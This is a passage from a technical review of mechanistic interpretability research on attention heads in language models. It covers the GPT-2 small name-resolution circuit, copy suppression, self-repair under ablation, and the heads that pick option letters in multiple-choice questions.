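When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over their function.

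The researchers repeated the path patching on the damaged model and picked the eight unclassified heads with the largest helpful effects. They called these backup name movers, although the eight do not all behave alike in the intact model. Four attend and write much like the name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second. The researchers chose these eight somewhat arbitrarily, and other choices made little difference to the circuit's performance.

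### A second "Mary"

The three-step algorithm relies on only one name being repeated. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that if the prompt includes "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", both names occur twice, and it is unclear which one the circuit should suppress. If another sentence about Mary is added, her name occurs three times, and the circuit should answer "John".

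Wang and colleagues tested whether knowing the circuit would help them find the model's weaknesses, and it did. When they added a second "Mary" to the prompts, the logit difference fell to 1.23, and "John" scored higher than "Mary" in 23.4 percent of cases instead of 0.7 percent. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John".

The model still favored "Mary" in more than three quarters of these prompts, although an algorithm that drops every repeated name would have had no name left to output. The model must be using some other difference between the two names. The algorithm describes the ordinary case well, but the heads do not implement it exactly.

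### Other models, other circuits

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how far these results extend beyond one network by comparing models trained in the same way from different random starting points. Each pair of prompts contained the same two names but repeated a different one, so the right answer to one prompt was the wrong answer to the other. At the last position, they replaced the outputs of a few heads with those from the partner prompt. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if this switched which name the model ranked higher in more than 90 percent of pairs.

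In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set had three heads. This is consistent with the full circuit having 26 heads, because a few heads can redirect the computation while the rest of the network runs normally. In five other models with the same architecture, two heads were enough, although all six models had similar accuracy, from 98.9 to 99.8 percent.

The differences were larger among ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a model of similar size. All ten ended with 91 to 99 percent accuracy. One head was enough in two of the runs, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the remaining run, the smallest set the researchers found had five heads. The mechanism also kept changing during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 on, but the share of prompts on which the best single head could switch the answer fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29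 percent. A list of particular heads therefore applies to only one trained network, and perhaps to only one point in its training.

Several models seem to share the general route from the repeated name to the last position. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers six models, including LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In each one, a small part of the activations at these two positions carries the information about which name is right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, removing this part at both positions lowered the score to 0.55 or less in the five models other than GPT-2 small. Removing it at only one position left these five at 0.72 or higher. In GPT-2 small, removing it at the repeated name alone lowered the score to 0.52. The other five models thus seem to have more than one way of passing the information on, although in some of them removing a larger part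 at a single position was enough.

Heads can also keep the same roles while the signals between them change. Franco and colleagues found that mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same heads for the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but that the signals were partly specific to each language. The Spanish and Portuguese circuits were the hardest to tell apart. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names.

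The task may not need such a long chain of heads. Adhikari trained a two-head model only on a bare version of the task, and it solved that version in a single layer by cancelling the wrong name in the logits. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the wrong name loses most of its attention first.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head in each, which behaved more like GPT-2 small. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100 percent, compared with about 93 percent for the values and 27 percent for the keys. Even this small model had learned to use one head to direct another's attention. The two-head, one-layer model also depended on position information, reaching only about 70 percent accuracy when Adhikari trained it without any.

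GPT-2 small was trained on general text, where resolving names is one task among thousands. Adhikari suggests this may be why its circuit for that task is more complicated than it needs to be.

### Damaging the circuit and restoring it

Further training can strengthen or reverse the circuit. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small on three versions of the task, in which the answer was the correct name, a random name or the subject's name.

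Training on the right answers raised the logit difference to 6.32 after one pass through the data and 26.83 after 100. The existing heads performed the same functions more strongly, and additional heads began to perform them too. One former backup head, 10.10, became a regular name mover, and its contribution to the logits rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

Training on random names weakened the link between the prompt and the answer. After three passes, the five highest logits for "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to" were:

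| Token | Logit |
|---|---|
| Mary | 21.70 |
| Elizabeth | 21.40 |
| Melissa | 21.34 |
| Christine | 21.24 |
| Stephanie | 21.08 |

"Mary" still ranks first, but it is only about 1.35 times as probable as "Elizabeth", a name that is not in the prompt. The model still predicts a name and ranks "Mary" above "John", so it would pass a test that compares only those two. Chhabra and colleagues traced the damage to the S-inhibition heads, which now steered the name movers away from both names. The name movers had also lost their ability to copy the correct name.

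Training on the subject's name reversed the model's answer. After five passes, the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now raised "John" and lowered "Mary", and the S-inhibition heads had lost almost all their effect.

In both cases, retraining on the right answers restored the original mechanism, often in a stronger form. Most of the changes, in both directions, were in heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified as part of the circuit, which supports their account.

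### Why one study reports 79.7 percent accuracy

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small got only 79.7 percent of 300 prompts right. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the sentence with its most probable tokens and counted the answer as right only if the first word was "Mary". An answer starting with "the" or "his" was wrong, even if "Mary" had a much higher logit than "John". Wang and colleagues (2022) tested only whether "Mary" had a higher logit than "John", so the two studies measure different things, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their result as in line with the earlier one.

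Most of the failures came from prompts whose object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, but on only 19 (7.5 percent) of the other 255, which had objects such as a drink or a book. Across five sets of prompts generated with different random seeds, overall accuracy ranged from 79.7 to 85.7 percent, and the model failed on at least 75 percent of the prompts with "the keys" in each set.

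The paper does not list the wrong words. But "gave the keys to the" is a natural way to continue, so in many of the failures the model may have predicted "the" rather than a name. If the model ranked "John" above "Mary" as rarely as in the 2022 study, it would have done so in only about 2 of the 300 prompts, far fewer than the 61 failures. The low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model confuses the two names. It fits better with the average probability of 49 percent, which left plenty of room for other words.

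The researchers also used sparse features at the input to layer 8 to look for a cause inside the model. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys" and was, on average, about 56 times as active in failed prompts as in successful ones. Removing it did not help, as accuracy on the prompts with keys fell from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. With four other random seeds, different features were most strongly associated with failure. The "cryptographic keys" feature seems to respond to the word "keys" without causing the failures, although several features together, or an earlier layer, could still be responsible.

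### When the model really does choose "John"

The opposite test looks only at prompts where the model prefers the wrong name. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found 884 of these among 100,000 prompts and checked whether the 26-head circuit makes the same mistakes. When they replaced all other heads with averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those the model got wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, the circuit chose the right name in the other 84.8 percent, which makes it more accurate at the task than the model it is supposed to explain.

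The result depends on which activations are used as replacements. With activations from other prompts instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6 percent of the errors, but its agreement on the correct answers fell to 91.2 percent. Circuits from three automated methods had the same weakness, and with averages they reproduced between 11.4 and 41.7 percent of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts by restoring the outputs of other heads at particular positions, making 63 additions in all. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced between 17 and 41 percent of the errors.

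The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, and many of them depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads drew from the object with information from the same prompt about a "snack", the circuit gave the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. Holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement undid 68 of these corrections. The object can therefore affect how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name, and the name movers then attend too much to "John". Patching only this altered S-inhibition signal into the name-copying heads' queries made the original circuit produce the wrong name in 120 of the 137 cases.

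A second cause of the errors lies in the keys, which the original study had largely set aside. Five heads in the first layer change the representation of the right name at its own position. Later MLPs change it further, and the name movers then attend to it less. Patching the altered keys at this position into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. "Mary" can thus lose some attention because of how the model represents that name, as well as how it handles "John".

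## Why do some heads push down the token that is ahead?

GPT-2 small's circuit for names contains two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, even though "Mary" is the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that on ordinary web text, 10.7 (which they write as L10H7) mostly lowers the logits of tokens that earlier layers favour and that already occur in the text. Such a token can be a bad guess, but in the sentences about two names it happens to be the right one.

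### "All's fair in love and"

After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small favour a second "love", although the saying continues with "war". Copy suppression then works in three steps:

1. Earlier components write in the direction of "love" at the last position.
2. This makes the query of head 10.7 match the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV matrix produces an output that points away from "love", which lowers the logit of "love".

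The head needs no information about "war". Suppose there are three candidates and the head lowers "love" by 2:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 3 | 67% | 1 | 21% |
| war | 2 | 24% | 2 | 58% |
| peace | 1 | 9% | 1 | 21% |

"War", the correct token, becomes the most likely, but the probability of "peace" rises in the same proportion. The entropy rises from 1.20 to 1.41 bits, so the distribution is less narrow than before.

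To find out how typical this is, McDougall and colleagues measured the loss, which training minimises and which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They sampled from the 5 percent of predictions where head 10.7 had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of the head's overall reduction in loss. In 80 percent of the sample, a token from the text met three conditions. It was among the top ten predictions that the logit lens showed at the head's input, it received one of the head's two highest attention weights, and it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In one example, the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe" continues with "passwords", and the head lowered the logit for a third "Adobe".

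### Where the three percentages come from

McDougall and colleagues tested the last two steps on the head's weights alone, without running the model on any text.

To study the OV circuit, researchers took each token's vector after the first MLP, which in GPT-2 small represents the token better than the raw embedding does, and multiplied it by the OV matrix and the unembedding. This gives the change in every logit if the head attends only to that token. For 84.70 percent of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. The exceptions included many function words, such as "of", "the" and "their". On real text, the attended token was among the ten lowered most in 78.24 percent of cases where the head put more than 10 percent of its attention weight on a position.

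For the QK circuit, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query's input, as if the residual stream predicted that token and contained nothing else. They compared the query with the key of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72 percent of tokens, the token's own key got the highest attention score. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so the head might just match identical tokens. To check this, they built the query from the token's input representation instead, and the match was much weaker.

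The third number comes from real text. The researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, using two filters. From each attended position, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that position's own token. They also kept only the 5 percent of positions whose tokens the logit lens ranked as the likeliest to come next, and replaced the output from the others with averages. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

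$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{filtered}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}_{\text{filtered}}$ is the average divergence with both filters, and $\overline{D}_{\text{ablated}}$ is the average divergence when the head's whole direct effect is mean-ablated. The two filters together preserved 76.9 percent, the filter on the output alone 81.1 percent, and the filter on positions alone 95.2 percent.

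### What the idealised setting leaves out

A real residual stream always contains more than one token's unembedding vector. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the real keys to the idealised ones, the attention on the important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The queries are harder to idealise. When they recomputed the attention using only the directions of the predicted tokens, they preserved 25 percent of the head's effect. Including related words and fitting a scale and an offset for each vocabulary token raised this to 61 percent. Something else in the query also affects where the head attends, but they could not say what it represents.

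The 76.9 percent does not cover this gap, because the filters leave the head's real attention weights in place. It describes what the head does once it attends, and the researchers say they cannot predict exactly when or how strongly it will act. The share falls to 45 percent under a different measure, which requires the filtered head to reproduce the change in loss on each prediction. The same filters also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so zero is the wrong baseline, though none of those heads scored as high as head 10.7.

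The head suppresses related tokens as well as exact copies. In 42 percent of the cases on real text, the attended token was among the ten tokens lowered most, but another token was lowered more. In 90 percent of these cases, the token lowered most was closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

### Why would training produce such a head?

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories and do not choose between them.

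One explanation is that the head reduces overconfidence. Suppose there are only two candidates, and a model raises the leader from 90 to 99 percent. If the leader is right, the loss falls by 0.10. If it is wrong, the loss rises by 2.30, because the other candidate has dropped from 10 to 1 percent. The extra confidence therefore lowers the expected loss only if the leader is right more than 96 percent of the time. Most heads in GPT-2 small lower the entropy of the output, but head 10.7 raises it. Removing its direct effect on the logits would normally be expected to make an overconfident model more overconfident. However, the removal reportedly tips the model from net overconfident to net underconfident, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the head reduces overconfidence.

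 The measurement of entropy is therefore the clearer evidence for this theory.

The head does not reliably correct individual predictions, since it makes almost as many worse as better. This is compatible with hedging, which slightly worsens the prediction whenever the leading token is right, but many other late heads have similarly mixed effects.

Another theory is that early heads learn to copy words crudely, because a word that has occurred once is more likely to occur again, and that negative heads then form to correct them. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives evidence about this order by following the task with two names through the training of Pythia models. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name above the repeated one in only 32 percent of prompts, well below chance, while its predictions on general text kept improving. Some heads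 were already copying the repeated name, but head 8.9, which lowers that name's score in the finished model, put less than 1 percent of its attention on the second "John". By step 3,000 it put 85 percent there, and accuracy was recovering.

Dahiya and Blondin then moved the fully trained head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35 percent of the way to its final value. In two larger Pythia models, the same change closed 68 and 41 percent of the gap. Copying thus came before suppression in these models, as the theory predicts. Dahiya and Blondin don't settle why suppression came later. It might be because suppression is useless until some part of the model copies, or because something in the training data leads the model to learn copying first. Their head also lowers the logit of the wrong name, so it helps with this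 task, whereas head 10.7 in GPT-2 small hurts performance.

The third theory concerns the shared embedding matrix, which by itself tends to make GPT-2 predict the current token again. Sharing the matrix can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which have separate matrices.

A head can also suppress copying without access to the prediction. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which the copying head and the suppressing head work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output. It seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's effect, which fits calibration better than correction of an earlier mistake.

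Heads that oppose the leading answer can lower accuracy on a particular task, even if they help on average. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models four labelled examples of a hidden rule about pairs of numbers and asked for the label of a fifth pair. Some heads supported the right label and others opposed it. Zeroing the opposing heads raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 54.6 to 61.4 percent, where guessing would give about 50 percent. One group of heads that opposed the right label on a rule task supported the right answer when the model had to give antonyms.

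Heads can also push down a token because of what the prompt asks for. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines heads in Gemma 3-12B that help push down the original answer when the question contains a negation. Undoing one head's response to the answer tokens made the original answer about 14 percent more probable. But suppression may be the smaller part of how models handle negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), attention outputs in the middle layers pushed down words related to the excluded answer in just over 30 percent of examples, and more often they built up the new answer. Most heads contribute moderately to both promotion and suppression, according to *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), a study of questions with several right answers.

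### Self-repair

Negative heads complicate ablation because their output depends on the heads that a researcher removes. Suppose a name mover adds 4 to the logit of "Mary", and a negative head that reads this output subtracts 2.8. Together they add 1.2. Without the name mover, the negative head subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 1.2 instead of 4. The model appears to have repaired the other 2.8, although no component has taken over the name mover's work.

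Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. In the example this is −1.2 − (−4) = 2.8.

In the names task, McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured how much each later component's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total change. When the researchers replaced only the input that these heads receive from the name movers, the heads attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", which confirms that the name movers direct their attention.

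Much of the remaining repair comes from backup heads, which respond in the opposite way. They copy names, but they attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. Removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to that name more and raise its logit. This response depends little on the direction of "Mary" in the unembedding, so the backup heads must be responding to some other signal. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out that one of the eight backup heads lowers the name's logit instead.

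McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair between whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it could teach the network to compensate for missing parts. Rushing and Nanda extended the measurement to single heads and general text. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

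Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from another head or MLP. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges all the remaining logits. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They also found individual MLP neurons that behave like the negative head in the example.

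They suggest a more general reason for the rest. If each layer refines the prediction already in the residual stream, several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first one to do it leaves less for the others. If that head is removed, a later one can do the job instead. The backup heads fit this idea, since they also move names on ordinary text. Induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to have such replacements.

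### Every ablation is a dose

An ordinary ablation compares the network only before and after the intervention, so it can't show whether a component switches on in response to the damage or was already responding in proportion to its input. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of the intervention instead.

They used pairs of prompts with opposite answers. If a component has activation $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

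$$a(\lambda) = \frac{1+\lambda}{2}\,a + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,a'$$

At a dose of $\lambda = 1$, nothing has changed. At 0, the component no longer distinguishes the two answers, and at −1 it signals the opposite one. At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right answer, by replacing its activation with the one from the partner prompt under a matching dose. They proposed that this contribution follows a straight line:

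$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ does not depend on the dose, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is a fixed property of the model for that task. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight. Its contribution rises as the original signal falls, which looks like compensation if you compare only two points. A component that switched on after damage would instead give a flat line followed by a jump.

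The main experiment asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict, and the researchers varied the dose on these. Of 81 later components, most of them neurons, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 that reinforced the signal. (They had selected components connected with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.)

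They then turned to the names task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the source of the signal and 300 pairs of prompts at each dose. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, where the change can reach them:

| Head | Role in the circuit | Slope | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup name mover | −0.084 | yes |
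| 11.6 | backup name mover | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | no, curved |
| 11.9 | backup name mover | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup name mover | −0.012 | no, about flat |
| 10.1 | backup name mover | −0.004 | no, about flat |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights, and head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope. Lowering the dose from 1 to 0 raises its contribution by about 0.89 without changing how the head works. The response of head 11.10 may be curved because it also responds to 10.7. When the researchers changed 10.7 together with the two name movers, the response of 11.10 became close to a straight line.

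Differences in dose may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, because replacing a head with its average gives a different dose on every prompt. The straight line no longer holds for doses outside the range from −1 to 1, which occurred in 8 percent of pairs for head 9.9 and 40 percent for head 9.6.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) defend the older view that ablation activates dormant backups. When they removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those heads at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, so their response did support the answer. To find backups, Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much more their removal matters once the name movers are gone. This ranking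 identified the documented backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

These results conflict less than the two descriptions of them do. Backup heads that already contribute 0.57 are not fully dormant, and Gong and colleagues found that their response grew gradually as more name movers were removed. But a tripled contribution is more than the small slopes in the table suggest, even allowing for the different measures and for the third name mover, which Ahmad and colleagues left in place. The evidence for a standing counterweight is therefore strong for head 10.7 and weaker for the backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component would be a true switch if it had almost no response in the intact model and became active after an ablation, and that their work does not rule out such components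 elsewhere.

The straight line is also an approximation. The doses held back for testing lay between those used to fit it, and in the main experiment, interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the results at those doses better than the line did. In GPT-2 small, leaving the unaltered model out of the fit changed which heads passed the test.

### Lowering a token or lowering a position

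Head 10.7 has to attend strongly to "Mary" to lower that token's logit. The S-inhibition heads instead lower the attention score at the position of "John", so the name movers copy less from there.

With equal attention weights, the toy copying head from earlier adds 2.5 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John". If the attention score for "John" falls by 1.4, the head adds 4 to "Mary" and 1 to "John", so the logit for "John" is still higher than it would be without the head. Even a weight of zero would only stop this head from raising the logit for "John", and other heads could still copy the name. A negative head, by contrast, can push the logit below its starting value, whichever component had raised it.

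When a position loses attention, that attention moves to other positions in the text, and the head then copies whatever is there. Probability lost by a token moves instead to other tokens in the vocabulary, including ones that appear nowhere in the text.

The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that picked out the one foreign city in 98 percent of the test sentences is a clear case of lowering positions. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression and traced it to the head's queries and keys. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. The average similarity between countries and their own cities was +0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 after the head's query and key matrices had transformed the vectors. For cities in other countries, the average after the transformation was +0.01. The head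 therefore gives low scores to the country's own cities, and the softmax leaves more weight for the foreign city without the head needing to recognise it as foreign.

The same pattern appeared with footballers. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid. The pattern is less consistent on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples contain no places, and others link places that all belong to one region. In the text about Zambia, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with each of the 51 other African countries except Zambia. The attention had a median of 0.27 and mostly stayed well above the 0.08 measured for Zambia itself.

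None of these measurements shows which next token becomes more likely.

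## How does a model choose among options listed in the prompt?

A multiple-choice question lists the candidates in advance. If the prompt ends with "Answer: (", nearly every sensible continuation is an option letter, so the model mostly has to choose among a few tokens. It has to work out which option is right and then find its letter, and it can fail at either step.

Smaller models have trouble giving the letter of the correct option. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested DeepMind's Chinchilla language models on exam questions with four options. The version with 7 billion parameters got 32 percent right when they scored the answer texts, but 26 percent, about chance, when they scored the letters. The version with 70 billion parameters got 65 percent with the texts and 68 percent with the letters. In a simpler test, the question named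 a token and the model had to give the letter of the option that contained it, and only the largest model did better than guessing.

### Correct letter heads

Lieberum and colleagues searched the largest model for components that raise the correct letter's logit. They measured each component's effect on that logit relative to its average effect on the logits of all four letters, which leaves out anything that raises all four equally. 45 components, made up of 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80 percent of the positive direct effect. Replacing the outputs of all 45 with their outputs from a prompt with a different correct answer was enough to make the model give that other answer most of the time.

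Some of these heads were correct letter heads, which attend from the last position to the letter of the right option and copy it to the logits. Other heads attended to all the letters about equally, or always to the same one.

In an option such as "(B) 1945", the letter comes before the year. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "B" can't contain information about whether 1945 is right. The correct letter heads must get information about which letter to attend to from elsewhere. Lieberum and colleagues traced this information to heads they called content gatherers, which attend from the last position to the end of the right option's text. The content gatherers' output changes the correct letter heads' queries.

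The query and key seem to match partly on an option's position in the list, such as "second item", and partly on its letter. When random letters replaced A, B, C and D, a simplified version of the heads' attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Lieberum and colleagues found no sign that the match uses a general "correct label" property. They also did not explain how the content gatherers find the right option.

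*Answer, Assemble, Ace* extended the search to three smaller open models and found that one to three middle layers determine the letter. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the decisive layer was 24, and a single head there produced most of the effect. The later MLPs raised the scores of all the answer letters alike, while attention widened the gap between the right letter and the others.

### "In what year did World War II end?"

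Kamath and colleagues took up the open question with Claude Haiku 3.5. Their prompt asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answers "B". As with Aunt Sally, an ordinary attribution graph shows what the heads copied but not why they attended there, so the researchers used QK attribution to break the attention scores down into pairs of features. Their account is roughly this:

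1. As the model processes "1945", features that mark a correct answer become active there. They seem to draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for the end of the war in the question.
2. The letter "B" comes just before, so earlier heads can copy it to the same place.
3. At the last position, the query contains features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. These match the correct-answer features, so a small group of heads attends to option B.
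4. The heads' OV circuits copy the letter, which raises "B". Kamath and colleagues also expected the copied letter to direct later heads to the "B" label itself, much like Chinchilla's correct letter heads.

Part of the query is the same in every text, and this part also matches the correct-answer features. The heads are therefore always biased towards correct answers, and the bias is stronger when the text requires a multiple-choice answer.

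Suppose the correct-answer mark raises the attention score of option B from 1 to 4, while the other two stay at 1. With these scores, as in the Aunt Sally example, a head that attends only to the options puts 91 percent of its weight on option B. If the head then adds 5 times each option's weight to the logit of its letter, and the three logits started equal, "B" gets about 97 percent of the probability among the three letters. Without the mark, each letter gets a third of the probability, and moving the mark to option A makes "A" the answer.

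Kamath and colleagues tested this on the real model by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. They changed the correct-answer features only on the key side, so the change could act only through where the heads attended. They weakened the features on option B, first alone and then while adding them to option A or option C. The model's answer moved with the features, which is good evidence that the mark helps to choose the letter. (The altered stretch ran from the start of one option's content to the start of the next, so it included the line break and the next option's label.)

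The origin of the mark is less clear. The graph contained large error terms where information from the question should reach "1945", so the researchers couldn't trace that step further.

### The line break after an option

Similar marks appear in open models, often at the line break that ends an option. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained a linear classifier on the vectors at these line breaks to predict whether the model would choose the option just finished. They used school science questions with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The classifier did poorly on early layers and well from the middle layers on. It also ranked the options perfectly on a different task, about colours, without retraining.

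To test whether the model uses this information, they prepared pairs of prompts in which the right answer had different letters, such as "A" in the original prompt and "C" in the changed one. For that pair, they copied the value along the classifier's single direction from option A in the original prompt to option A in the changed one, and did the same for option C. If the model uses that direction to identify the right option, it should now favour "A". Copying these values closed 75 to 87 percent of the gap in the logit of "A" in the Llama model, but only 38 to 45 percent in Qwen.

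When the options were matched by content instead, the patch mostly had little effect. You would expect this if the direction marks correctness, because the correct content is already marked in both prompts.

Wong and colleagues also looked for the point at which the model settles on one option. After the last option, a classifier could already read the chosen option's place in the list from the middle layers. Shuffling the labels showed that the classifier couldn't read the option's letter until close to the answer. Patching the information about the choice right after the last option hardly changed the output, and it had a large effect only at the final "(". The early information may still matter in a form the patch didn't capture.

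Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found heads that read from these line breaks in Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They gave the models factual questions with four options, preceded by either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong option. Then they looked for heads whose output from the neutral run, when copied into the persuasive run, restored the right answer. Only a few heads in each model had much effect, mainly head 24 of layer 17 in Llama 3 8B.

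This head selects an option by attending to it, and its OV circuit copies that option. Patching in the head's whole output from the neutral run raised the probability of the right option by an average of 47.3 percentage points, and patching in only its attention pattern raised it by 42.1. Where the head attends depends mostly on one direction in the vectors at the ends of the options, and the option with the highest value along that direction gets the most attention. When Sun and colleagues raised this value at an option of their choice, all four models chose that option more often.

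A persuasive passage changes the same value. Heads in earlier layers attend to keywords in the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer, and change the direction at the options. This direction can therefore also favour a wrong option, so "correct" is a slightly misleading name for what it represents. The models still retain some information about the facts, since classifiers could tell the factually right option from the one the passage argued for, and a small trained correction to the heads' keys raised accuracy after persuasive passages by 12 to 41 percentage points.

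These heads also matter outside persuasion. When added context supplied the evidence needed to answer a question, the same head in Llama 3 had the largest effect of all 1,024 heads. Patching in its output from the prompt with the evidence switched the answer from "cannot be determined" to the right option in 44.6 percent of cases.

### When the options come first

A model can mark an option as correct only if it has already read what makes the option correct. The LessWrong post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* points out that this is not always possible. If the question comes after the options, the vectors at the option "1945" are the same whether the question is about World War II or the American Civil War. The same problem arises when a question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, because whether the first hand wins depends on the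 second, which comes later in the prompt.

The post's author tested Llama 3 models with the question before and after the options, using combinations of model and question type with at least 90 percent accuracy in both orders:

- Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct answered school science questions with 98.6 percent accuracy when the question came first and 91.8 percent when the options did.
- Llama 3.2-3B was perfect in both orders at finding which option was a given word.
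- Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct passed the threshold in both orders on matching words to definitions.

For each combination, the author listed the heads that together made up 80 percent of the direct effect on the correct letter. The lists for the two prompt orders were nearly identical, and the most important heads ranked the same in both. Models cannot mark the correct answer at the options when the options come first, so the author concludes that they mainly use some other mechanism in both orders.

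The author cautions that the tests cover only Llama 3 and that a list of direct effects gives an incomplete picture of a circuit. A mechanism based on correct-answer features might work through indirect effects or use the same heads.

Lieberum and colleagues' findings in Chinchilla make both possibilities quite likely. A correct letter head does the same job however the model found the right option, so it should be on both lists. The heads that find the option act largely by changing other heads' queries, and direct effects don't include that influence.

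A head that reads the options directly could also work whether they come before or after the question, though its inputs would differ. If the options come first, the model could work out "1945" while reading the question and then search the list for that year. The query would contain the year instead of a request for a correct answer, so it would match the year in the list instead of a mark of correctness. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that something similar happens in the content gatherers, whose queries might contain a compressed version of the question. Nobody has yet compared the query and key features for the two orders in one model, which would be the most direct test.

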